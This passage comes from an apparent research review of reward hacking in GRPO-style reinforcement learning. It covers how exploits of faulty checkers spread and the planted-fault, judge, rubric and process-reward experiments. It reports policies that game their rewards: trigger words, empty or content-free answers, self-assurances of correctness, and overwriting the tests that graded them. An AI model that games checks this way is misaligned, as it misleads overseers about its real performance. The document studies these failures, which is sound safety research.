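At first, training reinforces both exploiting responses and correct honest ones. As exploiting responses become more common, they raise the group mean. Once q passes one half, correct honest responses have negative advantages, even though the reward model scored them all correctly.

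Among honest responses, a correct answer scores one point more than a wrong one at every value of q. But as q rises, the policy produces fewer honest responses to compare, so it learns less about solving the problem. Getting better at solving the problem would not stop the policy from learning the exploit. If honest responses were always right, the baseline would be 1 + 0.5q and their advantage would be −0.5q, which is negative whenever any response exploits the error.

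A perfectly accurate critic would give the same advantages, because it would predict the average observed reward of 0.5 + q, which includes the unearned bonus.

The equation that Rad and colleagues derived for right and wrong answers also describes exploiting and honest ones. With mean-centring alone and honest accuracy held at one half, it becomes

dq/dt = η q²(1 − q)².

The time an exploit takes to become common is therefore roughly inversely proportional to its initial probability q, so one that starts at 0.1% takes about ten times as long as one that starts at 1%. As the probability rises from 0.1% to 50%, it spends 89% of the time below 1% and only about 1% of the time between 10% and 50%, so an exploit can go unnoticed for most of a run and then seem to become common suddenly.

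### Lock-in

When every response in a group exploits the error, all the rewards are 1.5 and all the advantages are zero. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) point out in *VeriGate* that when the rewards in a group are tied, only the KL penalty still moves the policy. Without that penalty, nothing moves the policy away from exploiting the error unless the trainer adds another loss.

Training makes a rare honest response less likely, even though it is the only response in its group that could have led the policy away from the exploit. If one correct honest response appears among seven exploiting ones, the group mean is 1.44 and the honest response's advantage is −0.44. GRPO divides this by the group's standard deviation, which gives −2.65, the lowest possible advantage in a group of eight.

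A yes-or-no judge makes this problem slightly milder, because an exploiting response cannot score higher than a correct answer. If all the other responses in a group exploit the judge and score 1, a correct honest response also scores 1 and has an advantage of zero. A wrong honest response has an advantage of −2.65, so on any prompt that the policy sometimes fails, exploiting still scores higher on average than answering honestly.

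How well a KL penalty prevents lock-in depends on its size. If training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, the best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by exp(R/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. An exploiting response scores half a point more than a correct one, so the ratio of exploiting to correct responses grows by a factor of exp(0.5/β). Suppose the reference model exploits the error 0.1% of the time. The best policy then exploits it 23% of the time for β = 0.1, 98% for β = 0.05, and almost 100% for β = 0.01, the coefficient that El Mansouri and colleagues used.

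### Planted faults in an arithmetic checker

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested exploitable errors by planting them in a correct checker. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, sampling four responses per problem for 500 steps, and introduced one fault at a time. Before training, the models solved 21% and 16% of problems at the sampling temperature used in training. Afterwards, they scored as follows on 500 new problems:

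| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing a certain polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
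| Accepts anything containing a certain technical word | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly slowed learning, as the J analysis predicts. Systematic false negatives did little harm because the policy learned to avoid the format that the checker rejected. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen switched to Chinese, OLMo learned to write answers that the language detector misclassified, and both models then learned the arithmetic.

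Systematic false positives did much more damage. When the checker accepted approximate answers, nearly every response passed by about step 50. Responses then received the same reward, so learning stalled at the accuracy the policy had reached. The two trigger words had very different effects because learning to use a word could also change the rest of the answer. The policy kept doing arithmetic when it used the polite word, but with the technical word it adopted a style of writing in which it made up the result.

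The main runs showed the same pattern across three seeds, as did a 32-billion-parameter model. Results were also similar with Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, so the collapse does not depend on that step.

To find out which triggers do harm, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo3-7B once with each of 51 three-word phrases. They compared the results with the phrase's initial frequency and its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that responses containing the phrase would get from a correct checker. A positive value means that these responses are better than average. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

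| Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Gupta and Joshi summarise this result as damage that follows the product of the two numbers, but the four examples don't fit that summary. The phrase with the smallest product, −0.008, did no harm, while phrases with products of +0.011 and +0.033 limited the true reward to about 0.7. Egashira and colleagues treat the two numbers separately. A common phrase that correlates with bad answers causes collapse. A phrase that correlates with good answers causes a plateau even if it starts out rarer, because training on correct answers also spreads the phrase. A rarer phrase that correlates with bad answers tends to disappear.

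In the last case, the outcome seems to depend on whether the policy learns the arithmetic or the phrase first. At the start, the policy is usually wrong, so a phrase that guarantees the point raises its expected reward a lot. If the policy learns the arithmetic before it starts using the phrase often, most honest responses also earn the point, and using the phrase adds little reward.

The same reasoning explains the results when the technical word triggered acceptance only some of the time. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not end in full collapse. When it worked 50% of the time, the policy did not exploit the fault and learned almost as well as with a correct checker, because honest responses earn more reward than the trigger once their accuracy exceeds 50%.

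Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty checker with the correct one on some steps. Using the correct checker on one step in ten turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing the collapse required using it on every second step. Even in the runs that recovered, the policy usually kept producing the trigger. The faulty checker then accepted every response and gave no advantages, so the policy learned only on the steps with the correct checker.

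### Training against real judges

Language-model judges can have these faults without anyone planting them. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with GRPO. A rule checked each answer, and a small language model reviewed those the rule rejected. With an ordinary model as the reviewer, the policy averaged 57.3% on six benchmarks, versus 55.0% with the rule alone.

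Fine-tuning the reviewer to judge answers more accurately raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 on answers that the rule had rejected. The policy still learned to exploit the improved reviewer, and near step 450 the observed reward diverged from GPT-4o's verdicts, which served as the true reward. Even the best checkpoint from that run averaged only 55.6%. A verifier that gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning was not exploited.

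Chance also affects whether a policy learns an error. In *AdvJudge-Zero* (2026), which Gupta and Joshi review, ten runs on the MATH dataset used the same yes/no judge and differed only in their random seeds, and five of them collapsed. Most of the collapsed policies wrote empty responses, and in one run this behaviour had become fixed within about 170 steps. When a flaw starts out rare, a few chance samples early in training may determine whether it spreads.

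Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model grade its own answers. The reward was the log-probability of the model answering yes when asked whether a solution was correct. They subtracted the group mean from each reward but did not divide by the standard deviation. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training with correct labels. With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply, as the model filled its solutions with assurances that they were correct. Averaging the verdicts of four models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse.

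Showing the evaluator the correct answer did prevent collapse. Accuracy held steady when the evaluator saw the answer for 10% of prompts and fell only slightly at 1%. Egashira and colleagues needed to give far more help to prevent collapse. One possible reason is that a log-probability has no lower limit, so an evaluator that knows the answer can give a false solution a very low score. Without the division, a few such scores can outweigh many small errors.

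### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition problems using GRPO, with two process reward models as the only reward.

With a Skywork reward model, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. Rewording the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics removed 43% of the gain in reward, so that share came from style. The other 57% is not evidence of better reasoning either, since accuracy stayed near zero.

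With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen reward model, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. This reward model checks for mistakes, and each solution received the score of its worst step. The policy learned to write a single sentence that made no mathematical claim and so contained no mistake. An earlier direct attack, which searched for text that would raise the same reward model's scores, had failed. However, that attack could only add text to existing flawed solutions, while the policy could omit the solution entirely.

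The problems were too hard for the policy from the start, so these runs could not have shown much loss of ability. Agrawal and colleagues used easier problems, training two Qwen2.5 models on MATH with either a rule or the Qwen process reward model as the only reward. For the process reward, they multiplied the scores of all the steps.

| Policy | Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Rule | 71.1% | 39.8% |
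| 1.5 billion parameters | Process reward model | 31.2% | 14.2% |
| 7 billion parameters | Rule | 92.3% | 61.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | Process reward model | 92.0% | 61.0% |

The same reward model ruined the smaller policy but barely affected the larger one. Math-Shepherd, another process reward model, also did much less damage, although Agrawal and colleagues describe it as the weaker of the two reward models. The policy trained with it scored 36.2% on MATH-500.

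A process reward can also do harm when it is only part of the reward. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes agents trained to edit video with an outcome reward plus a process reward of fixed weight. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agents ran out of room before finishing in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3% when trained on the outcome reward alone. Reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 avoided the problem.

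Many faulty checkers never cause a collapse. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of programming problems whose unit tests let some wrong programs through. These false passes raised the training reward by about 8 points, but they did not increase over 800 steps or affect accuracy on new problems. Each flaw in the tests was specific to one problem, so the policy could not learn one trick that worked everywhere. In another study, eight models could overwrite the tests that graded them, but only two learned to do so without seeing examples first.

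### Why accuracy before training predicts so little

An accuracy test scores a judge on a fixed set of responses, so a flaw affects the score only in proportion to how often those responses trigger it. Training changes how often the policy's responses trigger the flaw. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of right answers, accepts 2% of ordinary wrong answers and accepts every response that exploits its flaw. Suppose also that honest responses are right half the time and exploiting responses are always wrong.

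| Share exploiting | False-positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.88 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.70 |
| 50% | 67% | 0.23 |
| 90% | 95% | −0.05 |

A test before training would give this judge a J of 0.88. By the time 90% of responses exploit the flaw, its J is below zero, although the judge has not changed. The exploit has an advantage from the first step, even while J is positive, because the judge accepts every exploiting response but only 46% of honest ones.

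Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested what predicts exploitation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO against seven yes/no judges, and tracked 14 kinds of empty or evasive response that such judges sometimes accept. The model produced these on its own in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so before most of the runs they fine-tuned it to produce each kind at a low, controlled rate.

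An exploit's exposure is the expected number of times it is rewarded per training step. It equals the exploit's starting frequency multiplied by the judge's acceptance rate for it and by the 256 responses in a step. An exploit took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The exploit that the judge accepted most often was first in only six of those runs.

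They also measured how well each quantity separated exploited from unexploited patterns in 24 of the runs, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Exposure scored 0.974, acceptance rate alone 0.937 and starting frequency alone 0.847. Separating the patterns by the judge's accuracy scored 0.379, which is worse than chance. The fine-tuned reviewer from Huang and colleagues' experiment was 97.9% accurate, and policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was fine-tuned from was 93.3% accurate, and policies exploited it in one of three.

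The number of steps before an exploit took hold was almost exactly inversely proportional to its exposure, much as the growth equation predicts. Extending that relation far beyond the data suggests that the original model, without the fine-tuning, would have needed more than 11,000 steps to develop an exploit, even if all 19 responses had been of one kind that the judge always accepted. The runs lasted 300 steps. The three without planted responses showed no exploitation, but a run that ends without a collapse may have been too short for an exploit to take hold.

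All the exploitation happened on hard problems. The vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of responses on those and about 65% on easy ones, so an accepted exploit scored much further above its group's mean on a hard problem. The hard and easy problems also came partly from different sources, which may explain some of the difference. Once one exploit had spread, it raised the group mean, and in six runs a second pattern that the judge accepted more often then spread too.

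These results come from one small policy with artificially raised starting frequencies. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, and exposure again correctly identified the first exploit every time. But exposure can only rank flaws that someone has already thought to test.

Checkers can also become less accurate when the policy isn't exploiting them, because a better policy writes different answers. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers missed more correct answers from stronger models, which solved harder problems and wrote their answers in less predictable forms. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. In medical training with rubrics, among the criteria that a weak judge newly credited, the share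 credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend.

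## Over-optimisation measured against a better judge

Experiments with learned rewards need a second, better measure of quality that has no influence on the updates. Researchers who plant a fault in an arithmetic checker can recompute every answer to see what training has done, but they can't recompute the helpfulness of a reply or the quality of a summary.

DeepSeek gave a brief early report of over-optimisation under GRPO, which occurred when it trained with a learned reward model for helpfulness while developing its reasoning model R1. A plot in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) shows the reward score rising during training while the pass rate on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, falls. The axes cover 700 steps and pass rates from 28% to 36%, so the fall cannot have been much more than eight points. The section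 on reward hacking does not give the run's policy size, group size or KL coefficient, or the step at which the two curves diverge.

DeepSeek attributes the fall in contest-programming performance to biases in the reward model. But a helpfulness model does not score contest programming, so a policy trained on perfectly accurate helpfulness scores could also get worse at it if nothing in the reward preserved the skill. Showing over-optimisation would have required a more accurate measure of helpfulness than the reward model.

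According to the supplement, DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference model with the latest policy in long runs, every 400 steps in one run with a 32-billion-parameter model. The KL penalty then gives less protection, because it limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it can get from where it started. This matters most with a learned reward.

### Dr. GRPO against a gold model

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the gold-model design from Gao and colleagues with a critic-free method. In their main experiment, they trained Pythia 1B to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The gold model, a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters, labelled about 116,000 pairs of summaries, and they trained a proxy the same size as the policy on those labels. They then used Dr. GRPO to train the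 policy on the proxy's scores for 2,000 steps, with eight summaries per post and a KL coefficient of 0.01.

The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose only until the KL divergence from the starting policy reached about 100, and then collapsed. For summaries of at most 53 tokens, a divergence of 100 means that the policy gave each token it wrote, on geometric average, at least six times the probability that the starting model would have given it. The proxy's agreement with the gold model on pairs of the policy's own summaries dropped towards 50%, which is chance. One summary from the end of training was a string of note-like fragments, several of them repeated, separated by slashes.

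The gold model rated the policy's summary above a human-written one 15.7% of the time before reinforcement learning, 55.8% at the best point during training and 21.0% at the end. The policy had lost nearly nine-tenths of its gain but was still slightly better than when it started.

Other models and tasks gave different results. On the same summaries, Qwen2.5 3B rose from 35.6% to 89.9%. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions, both Qwen models trained with Dr. GRPO performed worse than before training.

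### Advantages that a small change would reverse

Ono and colleagues assume that over-optimisation often comes from advantages with the wrong sign, which make a bad response more likely instead of less. Their method, SignCert-PO (Sign-Certified Policy Optimization), measures how easily each advantage's sign could flip.

A typical reward model turns a response into a list of numbers h, called features, and computes the score with a final linear layer, R = w·h + b. The Dr. GRPO advantage is therefore

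Aⱼ = w · (hⱼ − h̄),

where h̄ is the average of the features over the group. If the weights were w + δ instead of w, the advantage would change by δ · (hⱼ − h̄). This change is at most the length of δ times the length of hⱼ − h̄, so the smallest δ that could bring the advantage to zero has length

Δⱼ = |Aⱼ| / ‖hⱼ − h̄‖.

Ono and colleagues call Δⱼ the certified sign-preservation radius. It is small if the response scored close to the group mean or if its features are far from the group's average.

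SignCert-PO replaces each advantage with the least favourable value it could take if the weights moved by up to ε:

Ãⱼ = Aⱼ (1 − ε/Δⱼ).

For each batch, the trainer sets ε so that a chosen share q of the responses have a radius below it. The factor in brackets is negative for those responses, so the method reverses their weight rather than just reducing it.

Suppose four responses have advantages of +2.1, +0.3, −0.3 and −2.1, every response's features lie at distance 1 from the average, and ε is 0.5. The new advantages are +1.6, −0.2, +0.2 and −1.6. An advantage of +0.01 would become −0.49. So among the responses whose advantages are reversed, those that the reward model scored closest to average get the largest advantages in the opposite direction. The best setting for Pythia 1B was q = 0.4, which reverses 40% of the advantages in every batch.

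The following table gives the gold model's preference for the policy's response over the reference response. GPT-4.1 Nano was the gold model for the larger policies, Pythia 2.8B and Qwen2.5 3B. The earlier methods are UWO, which uses an ensemble of three reward models; BSPO, which restricts responses to those the original policy might have written; and AdvPO, which applies a penalty based on the reward model's estimated uncertainty.

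| Task and policy | Before training | Dr. GRPO | Best earlier method | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 47.0% (AdvPO) | 60.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% (BSPO) | 66.0% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 69.1% (AdvPO) | 72.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% (AdvPO) | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% (UWO) | 48.6% |
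| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 48.6% (AdvPO) | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO came first in five of the six settings and barely increased training time. Its largest gains were in the settings where Dr. GRPO had collapsed. On Pythia 1B, most of the 39-point gain came from avoiding Dr. GRPO's late decline, since stopping Dr. GRPO at its best point would have given 55.8%.

Without a gold model, a practitioner would not know when to stop training or how to set SignCert-PO's q. Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by the gold model's win rate. On Pythia 1B, SignCert-PO reached only 20.3% with q = 0.1, no better than Dr. GRPO.

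### Whether wrong signs cause the decline

A simple case shows why wrong signs might matter. Suppose the policy has a separate parameter (a logit) for each response and follows the exact gradient of the observed reward. The true reward then changes at a rate proportional to

Σ π(y)² A(y) A*(y),

where A is the advantage under the observed reward and A* the advantage under the true reward. If the two always have the same sign, no term in the sum is negative and the true reward cannot fall. In this setting, over-optimisation that lowers the true reward requires at least one wrong sign. Real networks offer no such guarantee, because changing the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others.

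Wrong signs cause over-optimisation only if the reward model's errors are systematic, because wrong signs from random noise cancel out over many Dr. GRPO updates.

Ono and colleagues demonstrate cause and effect only in a toy problem with eight actions. They gave two actions unusual features and designed the proxy to rank them highest, although both were worse than average. Dr. GRPO settled on those two actions and the true reward collapsed, while SignCert-PO avoided them. The result shows that sign errors can cause over-optimisation, but the design of the problem made that outcome almost certain.

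The evidence from language models is correlational. In the summarisation runs, the share of wrong signs grew under Dr. GRPO and stayed much lower under SignCert-PO. That would happen if wrong signs caused the decline, but also if something else pushed the policy towards strange text on which the proxy then made more mistakes.

SignCert-PO also seems to work differently on language models than in the toy problem, where the bad actions had distinctive features. Among the summaries, distances between features varied little, and the size of the advantage largely determined which responses were down-weighted. A variant that ignored the features and subtracted the same amount from the size of every advantage in a batch reached 54.3%, which accounts for 33 of the 39 points gained over Dr. GRPO. A response that the proxy badly overrates usually has a large advantage, so subtracting a small amount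 leaves most of its influence on training. The gain is therefore unlikely to come mainly from blocking badly overrated responses.

Smaller advantages also make the KL penalty relatively stronger, which could explain some of the gain. Ono and colleagues tried Dr. GRPO with stronger penalties, but coefficients of 0.1 and 0.2 did not improve the final win rate over 0.01. They list no coefficient between 0.01 and 0.1. With a coefficient of 0.001, both Dr. GRPO and SignCert-PO collapsed, so SignCert-PO cannot replace the penalty.

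A further test on Pythia 1B counts against the hypothesis. The proxy had trained on 2.3 million comparisons and was overfitting them. Compared with Dr. GRPO, SignCert-PO with q = 0.4 raised the proxy's average agreement with the gold model during training from 59.8% to 69.2%, but lowered the final win rate from 64.1% to 43.0%. Every other value of q tested also did worse than Dr. GRPO. These seem to be single runs, but they suggest that keeping the policy where the proxy ranks responses well does not ensure a better policy, since a policy that hardly changed would also stay there.

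A direct test would compare two training runs, one using the gold model to correct only the signs of the advantages and the other using it to correct only their sizes. Without such a test, the experiments are consistent with the hypothesis but do not establish it.

### Rubric judges

A rubric splits the reward into judgements on separate criteria, so researchers can check which criteria account for a gain. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, 19,800 science prompts. A weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) decided which of a prompt's criteria each response met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses on the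 same criteria, but its grades did not affect training.

Before training, the weak judge disagreed with the panel's majority on 17% of medical verdicts and 24% of science verdicts. The strong judge disagreed on about 8% in both subjects. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the last check. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it.

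| Judge used in training | Medical: wrong share of new credits | Science: wrong share of new credits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

During training with the weak judge, the reward rose sharply, but the panel's score improved much less and levelled off. Credit wrongly awarded on medical tasks increased by almost the same amount for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies.

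The share of new credits that are false can rise even if the policy earns no more false credits than before, because genuine ones can become rarer. For example, if 39 of every 100 new credits are false early in training, and the policy later earns the same 39 false credits but only 21 genuine ones, the share rises from 39% to 65%. The panel's score levelled off, which suggests that genuine gains did become rarer, so the increase probably reflects both some growth in exploitation and a shortage of real improvements.

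HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, is a better measure of the harm. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. This decline is much milder than the collapses in arithmetic and summarisation. With the strong judge, the score was still rising when training ended at 0.316.

GPT-5.4 sorted 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 36%, the judge had accepted a response that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it had credited something the response did not state, and in 29% it had accepted related content in place of the specific point. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges and throughout training, although the weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits. A stronger judge of this kind therefore makes fewer errors, but a policy can still exploit the same kinds of error.

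Mahmoud and colleagues also found a stopping signal that needs no second judge. They gave the policy the rubric, sampled responses, and measured how much less probability the policy assigned to those responses without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training judge's score peaked at or near the final checkpoint in every run, so it could not be used to decide when to stop training.

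A stronger judge cannot make up for a poor rubric. Capable judges who used the rubric preferred the policy trained with the strong judge, but Gupta and Joshi report that capable judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Training had over-optimised for the rubric itself, and a panel applying the same rubric could not detect this.

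Adding up rubric points may contribute to over-optimisation, because a weighted sum lets many easy criteria make up for missing a critical one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes medical training in which responses covered more of the rubric, but their appropriateness, measured on held-out physician criteria, fell below that of the untrained model. One response to an emergency did not advise calling 911 until after 2,165 characters. Grouping the same criteria and giving credit only when every criterion in a group was met recovered a third of the lost appropriateness, while shorter answers recovered almost none.

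Policies don't find every bias in a rubric judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that plants known biases in the judge. Gupta and Joshi report that policies learned to exploit six of eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 steps. Biases less closely tied to the task took longer to exploit.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

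How soon the two scores part depends on how fast the policy moves as well as on the errors in the reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, distinguish a reward model's accuracy from its reward variance. Accuracy is the share of response pairs that it puts in the right order. Reward variance measures how far apart it places the responses that the policy is likely to write:

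Var(R) = ½ E[ (R(y) − R(y′))² ],

where y and y′ are independent samples from the policy. A reward model that gives every good response 0.501 and every bad one 0.500 is perfectly accurate but has almost no variance.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

A thousandfold drop in variance therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the observed one. When the variance is small, the gradient and its higher derivatives are also small, so the gradient can't grow quickly during training.

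A second theorem shows that, for policies with a separate parameter for every response, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but scores one good response highly. Both theorems assume exact gradients and very small steps.

An experiment tested the theory by training Pythia 2.8B with RLOO and treating the scores of ArmoRM, a published reward model, as the true reward. Five proxy reward models were trained on ArmoRM's labels, each using a different mixture of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. Another reward model ranked responses in the same order as ArmoRM but gave them scores that were closer together.

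| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Proxy trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Proxy trained only on the existing dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the squeezed version raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a proxy raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the true reward under the proxies levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

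After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated with reward variance at 0.83 and with accuracy on the policy's own responses at −0.28. The negative correlation partly reflects the choice of reward models, which included one built to be accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. In a further experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score but was too inaccurate to produce the highest true reward.

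The theory applies most directly to RLOO and Dr. GRPO, whose advantages shrink along with the gaps between scores. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which would cancel a uniform shrinking of those gaps but would also enlarge small errors.

Comparing two reward models after the same number of training steps therefore doesn't separate how fast the policy learns from how good the reward model is. A policy trained with the higher-variance reward model may look better early in training and then over-optimise sooner.

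### Reward against distance from the starting policy

Gao and colleagues separated the two effects by plotting the gold score against KL divergence instead of training steps. Similar curves exist for critic-free methods. Ono and colleagues' curve for Dr. GRPO also rises and then falls, but they did not test whether the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted for PPO describes it. Razin and colleagues plotted the true reward against KL divergence for RLOO, and found that training with a more accurate reward model typically reaches a given true reward at a smaller divergence.

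*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) trained Pythia 1B with PPO on the same kind of summarisation task. The gold reward stagnated after the first 100,000 samples. Retraining the reward model at regular intervals, so that it stayed accurate on the policy's current responses, let the gold reward keep improving. When Ono and colleagues added this retraining to Dr. GRPO, the final win rate rose from 21.0% to 57.6%. They did not run PPO, so these results do not show whether the critic explains why PPO stagnated while Dr. GRPO collapsed.

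*Better Call Reward* (2026) gives figures for GRPO on legal reasoning at three early points in a run of 476 steps:

| Step | KL divergence | Observed reward | Accuracy on 84 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

The number of correct answers fell from 42 to 28 while the reward rose. From the start to the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions fell by 43 points. The answers also became 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

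Accuracy was already falling at a divergence below 0.01, more than ten thousand times smaller than the divergence at the peak in the summarisation experiment. Part of the gap may come from units, because some software reports KL divergence per token and some adds it up over the whole response. The task also matters, because a legal answer can depend on a word or two, so a policy can change its conclusions while most of its text stays the same. A KL limit that prevents over-optimisation on one task may therefore not prevent it on another.

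### Mistakes that the better judge shares

A gold model also makes errors. If its score is r + e_g, where r is the true reward and e_g is its error, and the proxy's score is r + e_g + e, then comparing the two reveals only e. The proxy shares e_g because it is trained on the gold model's labels and learns its mistakes. If both overrate long answers, a policy that writes longer answers raises both scores, and they don't diverge.

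This can happen even when the gold judge's labels played no such role. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Liu and colleagues (2026) that compared reasoning models with ordinary language models as training judges. Policies exploited the ordinary judges at every size. With reasoning judges, the policies learned to write responses that also fooled the gold judge, which made the exploitation harder to detect. These policies reached a win rate of 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark graded by a language model.

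A judge from another model family offers a partial check. Ono and colleagues had GPT-4.1 Nano and Gemma 3 27B regrade the Pythia 1B summaries, comparing each with the human-written one:

| Judge | Dr. GRPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork (the gold model) | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 28.6% | 78.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.3% | 43.7% |

SignCert-PO beats Dr. GRPO by a wide margin under all three judges, so that ranking does not depend on the Skywork model. But whether the trained policy writes better summaries than people do depends on the judge used. A comparison between two policies is therefore more reliable than an estimate of how good either one is.

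Adding more judges helps less than one might expect because their errors can be correlated. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models made such similar errors that together they were equivalent to about two independent votes. The panel in the rubric experiments has the same weakness. Its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, with F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 79% to 81%. But Mahmoud and colleagues counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it. If even one model wrongly accepted a credit, it was not counted, so the true share of wrong credits under the weak judge may have been higher than 65%.

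## What a learned critic would change

Adding a learned critic to GRPO or RLOO would not provide an independent check on the reward model, because the critic learns from the same scores as the policy. Gao and colleagues trained with PPO, which includes a critic, and the gold score still fell while the proxy's score climbed.

### What the critic learns

The critic's training loss is the average of (V(sₜ) − R)², where sₜ is the prompt plus the response so far. The prediction that minimises this loss is the average observed reward over all the ways the policy might finish the response:

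V(sₜ) = E[R | sₜ] = E[r | sₜ] + a + E[u | sₜ].

The random error averages out, but the shared error a and the systematic error u remain.

A good critic averages random scoring errors out of its baseline by learning from scores on thousands of prompts over many updates. But the advantage also contains the response's own score. At λ = 1, the advantage is R − V(sₜ), so the random error in R enters every token's advantage in full. With groups of eight, the sampled baseline adds only 14% to the variance from random scoring errors, so a perfect critic would remove at most that added 14%.

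A lower λ reduces the random error much more. The final score enters the advantage of token t with a weight of λ^(T−t), where T is the last token. At λ = 0.99, the advantage of a token 100 places before the end includes 37% of the response's random error, and that of a token 500 places before the end includes less than 1%. The rest of the advantage comes from changes in the critic's prediction. A larger group cannot reduce the error in this way, so a good critic is a real improvement when scores are noisy.

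A learned critic handles errors shared by all responses to a prompt less well than a group baseline, which cancels them exactly, because the critic has to predict them from the prompt. If a judge scores responses on an unfamiliar subject too low and the critic has not yet learned this, all those responses get advantages that are too low.

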